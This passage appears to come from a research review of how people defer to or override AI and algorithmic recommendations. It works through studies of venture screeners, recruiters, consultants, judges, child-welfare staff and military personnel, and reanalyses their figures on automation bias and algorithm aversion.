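The gap between 54% and 75% is more informative. Without AI, screeners disagreed with GPT-4 in 46% of cases, and seeing its recommendation reduced this by 21 points. If the recommendation moved nobody from agreement to disagreement, it turned almost half of the disagreements into agreement, which is a rough estimate of the group's switch rate.

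The study tested a model from 2023, and the researchers did not count most of the 228 screeners as experts. Trade publications such as iStart, in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, nevertheless covered the study as new research in September 2026 and described all the screeners as experienced. The study's benchmark was only the opinion of four people, since nobody knows how the rejected ventures would have done.

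In *Did AI Get It Right?*, MIT Solve considers letting AI filter out weaker applications automatically while guarding against wrongful rejections. But it was not confident enough to use AI-written rationales in feedback to applicants.

### Recruiters and consultants

Two well-known experiments on other professionals suggest that people misjudge when an AI needs checking. In one, described in HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, Harvard researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 CVs. Some recruiters had a more accurate AI, some had a less accurate one, and some had none. Those with the more accurate AI spent less time on each CV, followed the AI's advice more readily, and made worse judgments than those with the less accurate one.

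The likely reason is that people have less incentive to stay alert when the AI is usually right. If executives respond similarly, a better AI could make them worse at catching its remaining errors. It could still improve their decisions overall, because there would be fewer errors to catch. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the loss of attention outweighed the better advice, but that may not happen if the AI improves much more.

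Dell'Acqua and another team ran the second experiment in 2023, with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as thinking up new products, consultants who used it worked faster and produced better results. The researchers also designed another task that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. Consultants used a company's financial data and interview notes to recommend which of its brands to invest in. About 84% of those who worked without AI got this right, compared with 60 to 70% of those who used it.

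Boston Consulting Group summarised this as performing 23% worse, a relative fall equal to about 19 percentage points. Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4, and the task it failed may now be easy, so the 23% is not an estimate of how much using AI worsens a consultant's work today. The experiment still shows that professionals didn't recognise when they had reached the limit of the tool's ability, and newer tools have limits too.

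### "Cognitive surrender" among the public

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people recruited through a university laboratory and online. They use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents the findings as important for anyone who manages people, but Shaw and Nave did not select participants for management experience.

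Participants answered seven questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer on some questions and the tempting wrong one on others.

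The first experiment had 359 participants, with these results:

| | No AI | AI gave the right answer | AI gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions answered correctly | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Share of questions on which people consulted the AI | – | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Share of those on which they followed it | – | 92.7% | 79.8% |

Commentators usually quote the 79.8% figure, which overstates how much people deferred. It covers only the questions on which participants chose to consult the AI. Across all the questions for which the AI was wrong, they followed it on about 42%. Many would have given the wrong answer anyway, since people without AI got 54% of the questions wrong. The 14-point fall in correct answers when the AI was wrong is a better measure of the harm.

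The AI was right about half the time, and it helped more when it was right than it hurt when it was wrong. Participants who had it answered about 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for those without it. On these figures, an AI would have to be wrong on almost two-thirds of the questions before people were better off without it. That assumes they kept using it the same way, which they might not if they noticed the errors.

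Participants' confidence rose more than their accuracy when they had the AI. They rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for those without it, and their confidence did not reliably fall when the AI gave them more wrong answers. This matters for senior people because others often take their confidence as a sign that they have checked.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, a participant whose trust was one standard deviation higher (roughly the gap between an average person and someone more trusting than five in six) had about 3.5 times the odds of doing so. The link was stronger than the one Patton and Wickens found in their review. But Shaw and Nave asked about trust after the puzzles, so following the AI may have led people to report more trust.

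When people rejected a wrong answer from the AI, their own answer was also wrong about a quarter of the time. Romero (2026) reports in *A New Wharton Study on AI Warns of a Growing Problem* that when people consulted the AI and it was wrong, they replaced its answer with the right one 20% of the time and with a different wrong one 7% of the time.

### When deferring is the better choice

These puzzles were designed so that the AI was wrong. If an AI is usually better than the person it advises, overriding it makes decisions less accurate. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a draft paper by Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, tests whether AI is better than people at one kind of business judgment. In a contest, people and about 20 AI models predicted how much money 30 technology projects would raise on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products.

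The researchers collected the predictions between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the projects were still raising money, so nobody could look up the results and no model could have learned them in training. People and models read the same 500-word summaries, which left out the project's name and the money raised so far. The models had to choose which project in each pair would raise more.

The human rankings came from two groups. The researchers recruited 346 managers through Prolific, asked each to compare three pairs of projects, and combined their answers into one ranking. Three investors each ranked all 30 projects on camera without any technology. These investors were students or recent graduates of a leading MBA programme, with experience in fields such as venture capital and consulting.

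| | Match with the true ranking (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five projects' money that their own top five raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% | More than 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% | Less than 50% |
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 19% |

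We can use these figures to work out what overriding would cost. Suppose the best investor and Gemini judge 100 pairs and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on about 53 pairs and both wrong on 7. On the remaining 40 they disagree, and Gemini is right on 26 of them and the investor on 14. In general, if the AI is right with probability a and the person with probability h, then for a choice between two options:

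share of disagreements in which the AI is right = a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a))

Here Gemini is right in 65% of the disagreements. The investor gets 67 pairs right if she overrides Gemini whenever they disagree, 73 if she tosses a coin over each disagreement, and 79 if she always defers. She can beat Gemini only by recognising cases in which she is more likely to be right than it is. If she could identify all 14 disagreements in which she is right, she would score 93, so human judgment could add a great deal if people knew when to use it.

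Csaszar and colleagues also tried combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's. The combined ranking's match with the true ranking was 0.67, lower than Gemini's alone. They warn of an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgment to a better AI makes the result worse. However, they combined the rankings by formula, and the investor never saw Gemini's predictions. A person who could read the AI's reasons and choose when to override it might do better or worse.

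The managers were poor at ordering the projects, but they picked out the biggest successes about as well as the leading models, which may matter more to an investor. The gap between Gemini and the best investor fell just short of statistical significance, although Gemini's lead over the managers was significant. NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* says that the best human chose correctly about 60% of the time. The paper gives that figure in places, but the figure in its detailed results is 67%.

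Gemini was also the best of about 20 models, but we know that only because the projects have closed, and an executive has to choose a model in advance. In a second contest, with 26 projects and no human forecasters, the models' scores were lower and their order changed somewhat, though Gemini and the GPT-5 models stayed near the top. Claude models ranked near the bottom in the first contest, despite doing well on most standard AI tests. An executive who chose a model by its general reputation could easily have picked a weak forecaster, much as the consultants trusted GPT-4 with the wrong task.

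The Kickstarter contest may also suit AI better than most executive decisions do. Everyone in the contest had the same summaries, whereas the retail executive knows things about her company that she may never type into a chatbot. Thousands of strangers determined how much each project raised, but the success of her foreign shops depends partly on how well she and her staff run them. The contest therefore supports deferring to a good model when sorting many similar proposals, but it is much weaker evidence for deferring on a single large decision that the executive must carry out herself.

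### What makes people defer less

The screening experiment suggests that **explanations** can make people less likely to spot bad AI advice, even though people could use them to check it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result from a large experiment on classification tasks. According to ScienceToStartup's summary, the explanations made people rely on the AI more, even when it was wrong, without making their decisions more accurate.

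Experts may get more out of AI-written explanations. DHInsights describes a study in which adding such explanations to an AI's predictions did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, but did make their confidence better match whether they were right. An executive might benefit in the same way from an explanation about her own industry, though the study doesn't show how she would react to one about a subject she hardly knows.

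Lane, Boussioux and colleagues suggest showing people reasons for and against a proposal, or telling them how uncertain the AI is. Neither approach has had a proper trial with executives. Asking for the opposing case seems sensible, since Okumura's models became much more careful after a one-line request, but two fluent arguments could still fail to help a busy executive judge the proposal.

There is better evidence that incentives and feedback help people reject wrong AI answers. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some of the 450 participants 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them after every question whether they were right. These participants overrode 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed 92.2% of its right answers, compared with 87.6% in the control group, so they hadn't simply become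 more suspicious of the AI.

Participants given money and feedback still followed most of the wrong advice. They answered correctly 45.5% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 64.2% on a question they answered without AI. In the control group, the figures were 30.7% and 42.4%. Money and feedback made people more accurate in both cases, but did not reduce the drop in accuracy caused by wrong advice.

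Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, so we can't tell from their experiment which of them worked. Feedback seems more likely. Beck and colleagues found that a small bonus made no meaningful difference, while Jones and colleagues found that people learned to resist an unreliable AI only when they were told the right answers. Executives seldom get such feedback on the plans they drop.

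Time pressure had little effect on deference. In their second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per question. These participants were less accurate than those with unlimited time, but followed wrong advice about as often (72.3% against 74.6%). Rosbach and colleagues likewise found that pathologists under time pressure were no more likely to abandon a correct judgement after wrong AI advice. This is some evidence against the idea that executives defer mainly because they are rushed, although a 30-second limit on a puzzle is a poor model of an executive's busy schedule.

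Deciding first means committing to an answer before seeing the AI's. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this with online participants, along with two other ways of making people think: delaying the AI's answer and showing it only on request. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation straight away. People liked the most effective designs least, which may be a problem with executives, who can usually choose how they use their tools.

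Okoone recommends deciding before consulting AI, but the screening experiment it describes didn't test that. The experiment in *Beyond Black Boxes* didn't either, because everyone wrote a plan before using AI and there was no comparison group. Some participants still became more confident without improving their plans, so writing down a view first doesn't guarantee good judgment later.

Examining the advice more closely may also reduce deference. Lane and colleagues tracked screeners' mouse clicks and found that those who engaged more with AI rejections based on checkable grounds overrode them more often. We can't tell whether looking closely gave screeners doubts or those who already had doubts looked more closely.

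Whether accountability helps seems to depend on what people have to answer for. In a flight-simulator experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer errors of both omission and commission than students who weren't held accountable. Making students answer for other parts of the task, such as how quickly they responded, did not have the same benefit.

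No comparable trial has tested executives with current AI, but what they have to justify to their boards could matter a great deal. If the retail executive has to explain why she expected the shops to fail, she has a reason to check the AI's claims. An executive whose board judges her on how much the company uses AI has less reason to check its advice, and might be reluctant to report that she overrode it.

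## Records of overrides in companies and public agencies

Companies and public agencies have long used software to score job applicants, products and defendants, and some have kept records of when staff overrode it. These records cover recruiters, retail buyers, hotline staff, judges and job-centre clerks. Most of the tools date from before 2025 and gave only a score or a short recommendation. The records are good evidence on whether people override the right recommendations at work, but we can't learn from them how a chief executive responds to a chatbot that gives arguments for its recommendation.

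### The outcome nobody sees

Records usually don't show how the rejected option would have turned out. Suppose a recruiter ignores a test and hires ten applicants with middling scores over ten with high scores. If eight of her hires are still in the job a year later, we can't tell whether she chose well, because all ten of the people she turned away might have stayed. The same problem arises when a judge jails someone who might never have offended again.

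Comparing overrides with accepted recommendations doesn't solve this, because people choose which recommendations to override. If the recruiter mostly overrides the test when all the applicants look weak, her overrides will tend to turn out badly even if each one was the best choice available.

Researchers can get around the problem by comparing people who override often with people who rarely do, ignoring some overrides at random, comparing cases just above and just below a cut-off, or using a fault in the software.

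### Recruiters and a job test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied a test that 15 companies used to hire for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire, and an algorithm rated them green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). The companies encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire anyone. After the companies adopted the test, 445 recruiters hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

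New hires stayed about 25% longer once a workplace adopted the test, which was valuable because the median worker left after only 99 days and spent the first few weeks in paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an "exception" whenever a recruiter hired a lower-rated applicant and left a higher-rated one unhired. They then divided by the largest number of exceptions the recruiter could have made:

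exception rate = pairs in which the recruiter hired only the lower-rated applicant / largest possible number of such pairs

The exception rate is the number of pairs in which a yellow applicant was hired over a green one, divided by the largest number possible. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each. She has hired the yellow applicant over four greens, which makes four pairs. Hiring two yellows would have made ten, so her exception rate is 40%, even though half her hires went against the test. The study's average rate of 22% is therefore not the share of hires that went against the test.

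Recruiters who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. If a recruiter's exception rate was about ten percentage points above average, her hires stayed about 6% less time than those of other recruiters at the same workplace who chose from similar applicants. That is only about six days for a typical worker, but the companies hired tens of thousands of people.

The recruiters might have been choosing people who would work faster but leave earlier. Hoffman and colleagues had figures for output per hour at six of the companies, and found no sign that exceptions raised it. Green applicants might also have turned down offers, which the data didn't show, leaving recruiters to settle for yellows. But the pattern was the same when there were at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely.

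The researchers observed some of the missing outcomes because companies sometimes hired a passed-over applicant in a later month. Green applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed in the job 14% longer than the red applicant, and yellow applicants who had lost out to a red one stayed 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate was too uncertain to rely on.

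All this suggests that the recruiters overrode the test too often. But the researchers compared recruiters who made more exceptions with others who made fewer, so the results don't show that every override was a mistake or that banning overrides would have worked better. The recruiters generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues add that a manager's own knowledge may be more useful when the job is complex.

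### Merchants and a stocking tool

A US chain of car-parts shops let researchers test its overrides directly. Its software flagged poorly performing products for removal from particular shops, using data such as local car registrations, the weather and past sales. The company's buyers could keep a flagged product, and did so more than half the time.

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports that the company followed merchants' overrides in some shops and ignored them in a random selection of others. The experiment lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). If a merchant insisted on keeping a brake pad, some shops kept it and others dropped it, so the researchers could compare the results.

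Shops that followed the merchants' overrides made 5.77% less profit. For products new to the market, however, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because the great majority of products were older.

The researchers' explanation is that the software had no sales history for new products, while the merchants could learn from their suppliers what was selling. Car dealers handle repairs while a car is under warranty and buy the parts directly from manufacturers, so the manufacturers know early which parts are in demand. The researchers learned in interviews that merchants and suppliers talked about this all the time.

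Our retail executive's foreign shops are more like the new products than the established ones, because they have no sales history. She may have good grounds to override the AI if she has spent months talking to landlords and suppliers abroad, but the merchants' success with new products gives her no reason to trust a hunch alone.

*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* describes a later experiment in which merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the sales forecasts that an inventory algorithm used. Their changes raised profit by 4.92% on average compared with running the algorithm without them.

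The merchants probably improved results for established products too, because new products alone can't easily account for the 4.92% average gain in profit. Only 521 of the 17,476 products in Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele's web appendix, or about 3%, were in their growth stage. If the merchants had helped only with those, profit on them would have had to rise by about 165% to produce that gain.

One reason for the difference may be that these merchants corrected the algorithm's information instead of rejecting its conclusion. A merchant who knows that a supplier is about to run a promotion can raise the forecast and leave the arithmetic to the software. Similarly, an executive can give a chatbot the missing information and ask again. But the two experiments differed in other ways, and neither compared the two kinds of override directly.

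*Forecast value added in demand planning* (2025) found only weak evidence that planners who changed an algorithm's forecast used relevant facts the algorithm lacked. They often seemed to respond to irrelevant cues. Lowering a forecast usually improved it, especially when the cut was large.

### A fault in a child-welfare score

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving its child-protection hotline staff a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. Software calculated the score from public records on the family, and the staff then decided whether to send the case for investigation. When the score for the risk that a child would have to be placed outside the home was 18 or higher, the screen labelled the investigation mandatory. Staff could drop such a case only with a supervisor's approval.

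The county later discovered that staff had sometimes seen the wrong score because the software was getting some of its inputs wrong. Some database queries, for example, wrongly returned zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment, a real event that creates the comparison a researcher would otherwise have to set up. Researchers could not ethically have set up this comparison, because they would have had to show staff false scores for children who might be in danger.

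The researchers recalculated the score that each family should have had, then compared cases with similar displayed scores. For example, two families might both have shown a score of 13 when one should have had an 18. Among families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. If staff had simply followed the displayed score, they would have investigated both groups equally often.

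They seem to have chosen well. After an investigation, social workers decided that more than half of the families whose scores were too low needed services, compared with 15% of the other families in the same score range. This is encouraging evidence about errors of omission, the kind Skitka's students made when their aid failed to alert them to an event.

The staff were less successful with scores that were too high. They overrode 34% of all the cases that the screen labelled for mandatory investigation, and 43% of those that should not have had the label, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

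The 57% is not an over-reliance rate, because a family below the cut-off may still need a visit. Staff investigated about 45% of all the cases where they had a choice. To measure over-reliance, we would have to know how many of the wrongly labelled families staff would have investigated without the label.

These results also don't show that anyone noticed the fault. Staff may have acted on what the caller told them or what they read in the family's file. The most useful lesson may be that they could catch a bad score without knowing why it was bad. They had access to the original records and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who start after the tool arrives will do as well.

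The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the data behind each score might have exposed the fault, or might have discouraged staff from opening the files themselves. The second possibility is more worrying with chatbots, which readily summarize the evidence when they give advice.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the merchants' experiment because the wrong scores were not randomly assigned. Most were also close to the correct scores, and some differed only because the county's information about a family had changed since the call.

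### Judges and risk scores

In 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who had no record of violence. It was meant to keep those least likely to reoffend out of prison or jail. If a defendant's score was low enough, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative punishment, such as probation or a shorter jail term, but the judge was free to ignore the recommendation.

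Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that fewer than half of the defendants recommended for a lighter punishment received it. According to their figures in the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, the median judge gave the lighter punishment to about 40% of these defendants. In Kentucky, where the default was to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail, the median judge overrode the default about two-thirds of the time.

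Even 40% is too high an estimate of the score's influence, because judges would have treated some of these defendants leniently anyway. To isolate the recommendation's effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those just above it. The two groups were almost alike, except that only one had the ticked box. The box made a prison or jail sentence 6 percentage points less likely and shortened sentences by about 23%.

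The recommendation changed some decisions, but judges probably already agreed with it in many of the cases where they seemed to defer. The comparison is rough because the lighter punishment can include jail and judges may respond more strongly to scores far below the cut-off. The proportion of eligible defendants who avoided a harsher sentence also barely changed after the score was introduced, from 34% to 33%.

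Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and judges appeared to use them less over time. Reoffending is very hard to predict. Even under ideal conditions, the researchers' predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended.

Judges also had aims that the score left out. They were often lenient toward young people, who are more likely to reoffend but whom courts have traditionally considered less to blame. The scores raised young defendants' chance of a prison or jail sentence by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. The researchers estimate that the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. In the version published in 2024, they conclude that following every recommendation would have put fewer people behind bars overall but led to harsher sentences for the young.

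Whether these overrides helped therefore depends on what sentencing is for. A judge who spares a 19-year-old may accept that the score is accurate but also care about something else. Over-reliance and under-reliance rates can't classify her decision, because they assume that the person shares the goal the tool was designed for.

### What override rates can mean

The table compares the cases so far. The rates have different denominators, so a higher one doesn't necessarily mean that people were more independent.

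| System | Who could override it | How often they did | Whether overriding helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job test (Hoffman and colleagues) | Recruiters | 22% of the possible exceptions | Probably not, since frequent overriders' hires left sooner |
| Stocking tool (Kesavan and Kushwaha) | Merchants | More than half of recommended removals | It cut profit by 5.77% overall but raised it by more than 23% for new products |
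| Child-welfare score (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | Hotline staff, with a supervisor's approval for the highest risks | 34% of mandatory labels, and 43% of wrong ones | Often, especially when the score was too low |
| Sentencing score in Virginia (Stevenson and Doleac) | Judges | About 60% of recommendations for the median judge | It spared young people but probably kept more people behind bars |

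The merchants and the median Virginia judge both overrode more than half of the recommendations they received. The merchants thought they knew better what would sell, while the judges partly disagreed about what mattered. As with Anna and Ben, we could not have learned these reasons from the override rates alone.

Low override rates are also hard to interpret. Staff may rarely override a tool because it is nearly always right, because they have no time to check it, or because disagreeing with it causes them trouble. A Polish system for profiling the unemployed shows that a low rate might reveal little about trust.

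From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights, staff interviewed each person at a computer, and the system scored each piece of information from 0 to 8 and used the result to assign a profile. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that 2% of people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

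HIIG adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category, so clerks may have left profiles alone even when they disagreed with them. Clerks rarely changed the profiles, but that doesn't show they trusted the algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's decision to scrap the system, cites an official evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change.

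The records could also have missed some disagreement. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 set answers. A clerk who thought the algorithm would treat someone unfairly could in principle have chosen an answer more helpful to that person, and this would not have been recorded as an override.

Virginia's courts allow a rough comparison between overrides that require a written reason and overrides that don't. Judges must give written reasons for departing from the state's ordinary sentencing guidelines, and they follow those guidelines about 80% of the time. They needed no written reason to ignore the risk score's recommendation of a lighter punishment, and they ignored it most of the time. The paperwork may explain some of the difference, but the guidelines also cover a range of sentences and may be closer to what judges want to do anyway. Compliance with the guidelines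 stayed at about 80% even after it became a formal part of judges' reappointment reviews in 2009.

Fear of blame can also encourage people to follow a tool. Virginia used a separate score for sex offenders, which could only raise the upper limit of the sentencing range. Yet average sentences for these offences fell after it was introduced. Judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they face worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. The researchers suggest that a low score gave judges political cover to be lenient. They couldn't confirm this, but if they are right, some judges followed the score because it could reduce their share of the blame, whether or not they believed it.

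To interpret its override rate, an organisation could check whether its staff, like the hotline staff, override wrong recommendations more often than right ones, and how long they spend on each case. It could also remove a form or approval step required for an override and see whether the rate changes. If overrides rise sharply, that requirement was part of the reason the earlier rate was low.

### Chief executives and newer AI systems

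None of these records covers a chief executive, or an AI that discusses decisions with its user or carries out tasks itself. This is a large gap, because a chief executive's decisions differ from the recorded ones in ways that could matter. She doesn't need a supervisor's approval to override an AI, and she often has information it lacks, both of which should make overriding easier. But her big decisions are few and unlike one another, so neither she nor researchers can learn from hundreds of similar cases.

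Chatbot records would be harder to interpret than job-test records, which contain a rating, a list of applicants and a hire. In a chatbot conversation, the executive may have changed the question several times and received a different recommendation each time. Researchers would have to decide which answer counted as the AI's advice, and would still need to know what the executive had planned before opening the chat.

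For some decisions, though, she could obtain the missing outcome herself by running a small trial, which isn't possible with a merger. If the AI advises against her twenty foreign shops and she still believes in them, she could open two and compare their sales with the AI's forecast. Two shops might not represent the other eighteen, but she would learn more from them than from cancelling the whole plan.

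## Studies of officials, soldiers and political leaders

The evidence is weaker for people in more senior positions. Researchers have run experiments with cadets, soldiers and civil servants, but the main evidence on senior officers is their own reports of how much they trust AI, and the cases of political leaders come from a few remarks to journalists.

Armed forces have relied on automated systems for decades, and their crews have made fatal mistakes both by following them and by rejecting them. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missiles failed. Three people died, partly because the established practice was to default to the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on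 board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

### The aircraft-identification experiment

Horowitz and Kahn built an experiment around the same kind of task. Each participant went through these steps:

1. They learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.
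2. They practised on five aircraft, with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right.
3. In each of ten further rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features partly or completely hidden. This was their first judgment.
4. They then received a recommendation from a "team member", which was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst.
5. The description of this adviser said either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or that it was still being tested and trained.
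6. The recommendation was either right or wrong.
7. They kept their first judgment or changed it.

The researchers set steps 4, 5 and 6 at random. In about one round in nine there was no advice, and the first judgment was final.

This experiment, like the other before-and-after experiments, can distinguish deference from agreement. It also shows whether people respond to the word "AI", to claims about testing, or to neither.

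However, the advice was right only about half the time, regardless of how it was described, and none of the descriptions indicated this. Anyone who could identify more than half of the aircraft alone would have done best to ignore the advice, unless they could check it against the picture. Rarely changing one's mind was therefore a good policy in this experiment, but it would be a bad one with a system that was right nine times in ten.

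### What people who know more about AI do differently

Horowitz and Kahn first ran the experiment with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice, but that figure includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Because there were only two possible answers and the advice was right half the time, the adviser should have disagreed in about half the rounds, so the switch rate as defined earlier was probably closer to 46%.

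People changed their answers most often for a human analyst with extensive training, but when the adviser was still in training, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human.

The researchers also scored each person's background in AI, based on a short quiz, how much they had heard about AI and whether they had used it or written code. After advice from an AI, people with the least background had an estimated 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On their account, beginners distrust AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and people who know a lot trust it about the right amount.

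The evidence for the curve is weaker than this explanation suggests. The rise from 20 to 25% is small, and few participants knew much about AI; only 25 answered both quiz questions correctly. A switch rate alone also can't show whether people over-relied on AI.

Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, those with little background in AI corrected a mistake in about half of their switches between a right and a wrong answer. Those with the most background did so in nearly 70%. Knowing about AI may therefore help people choose when to follow it, which matters more than how often they follow it.

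Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the general public partly because fairly junior military personnel, rather than White House officials, would identify aircraft in practice. The task also differs from a head of government's work because participants could often check the advice by looking at the wings and tail again, while a prime minister who asks whether sanctions will work has nothing comparable to look at.

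### Cadets at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment at the United States Military Academy at West Point, which trains future Army officers. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course, and 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

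| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to the paper's text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed their answer after advice, according to its summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
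| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong, easier rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The paper gives two sets of switching rates and does not explain why they differ. In both, the cadets changed their answers about 40% less often than the public did.

The table's last row is the most informative because it covers only rounds in which the AI was wrong. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. Cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

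Both groups followed wrong advice far less often than Skitka's students, who followed it almost two-thirds of the time. One reason may be that the students did not have to commit to an answer first.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is hard to believe, because the AI was right in only about half of those rounds, so the cadets would have had to reject about 90% of its correct advice. Their first answers would then have been wrong in about 90% of the rounds in which the AI was right, although they had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly. The count probably includes people who gave the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and kept it. If so, we can't tell how often either group rejected correct advice.

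The cadets gave weight to claims about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively trained and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no reliable difference. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to these claims as a sign of well-judged trust, and outside the laboratory a thoroughly tested system usually is more reliable. In the experiment, though, the claims were unrelated to whether the advice was right. A supplier could exploit this trust by overstating how well it had tested its product.

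Training is one possible reason the cadets did better. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI, and 14% of them answered both quiz questions correctly, compared with 0.3% of the original nine-country sample. However, people's background in AI did not reliably predict whether they followed wrong advice once the researchers controlled for other differences. The cadets also took part three years after the public did, when chatbots were in wide use, and the analysis did not adjust for year or country. Kahn and colleagues, one of whom works at West Point, acknowledge that they can't prove training was the cause.

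The cadets' attitudes suggest that enthusiasm for AI need not mean deference to it. They were more excited about AI than the public and more convinced that it had beneficial uses. But more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI was more accurate than humans, by 6.9 percentage points, while in the public sample more people agreed than disagreed, by 26.6 points.

Most of the cadets were in their early twenties and decades away from high command. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with mid- and late-career officers, who may behave differently.

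### Israeli personnel and decisions to strike

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of an AI system used to choose targets. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause extensive harm to civilians and civilian property.

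Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what is evidently the same research, done with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. Giving them more detail removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

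Comparing the AI with human intelligence officers tests algorithm aversion well but automation bias poorly, because participants could have trusted the AI less than the officers and still trusted both too much. To measure over-reliance, the researchers would also have needed to include strikes known to be mistakes.

The extra detail could help or harm. The abstract describes it as encouraging more thoughtful evaluation, but in the experiment on screening new ventures, a written rationale made people follow GPT-4 more without improving their decisions. The effect probably depends on the kind of detail. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security, the second experiment showed participants three points of source data. People can weigh source data for themselves, but an AI's rationale may only restate its conclusion more persuasively.

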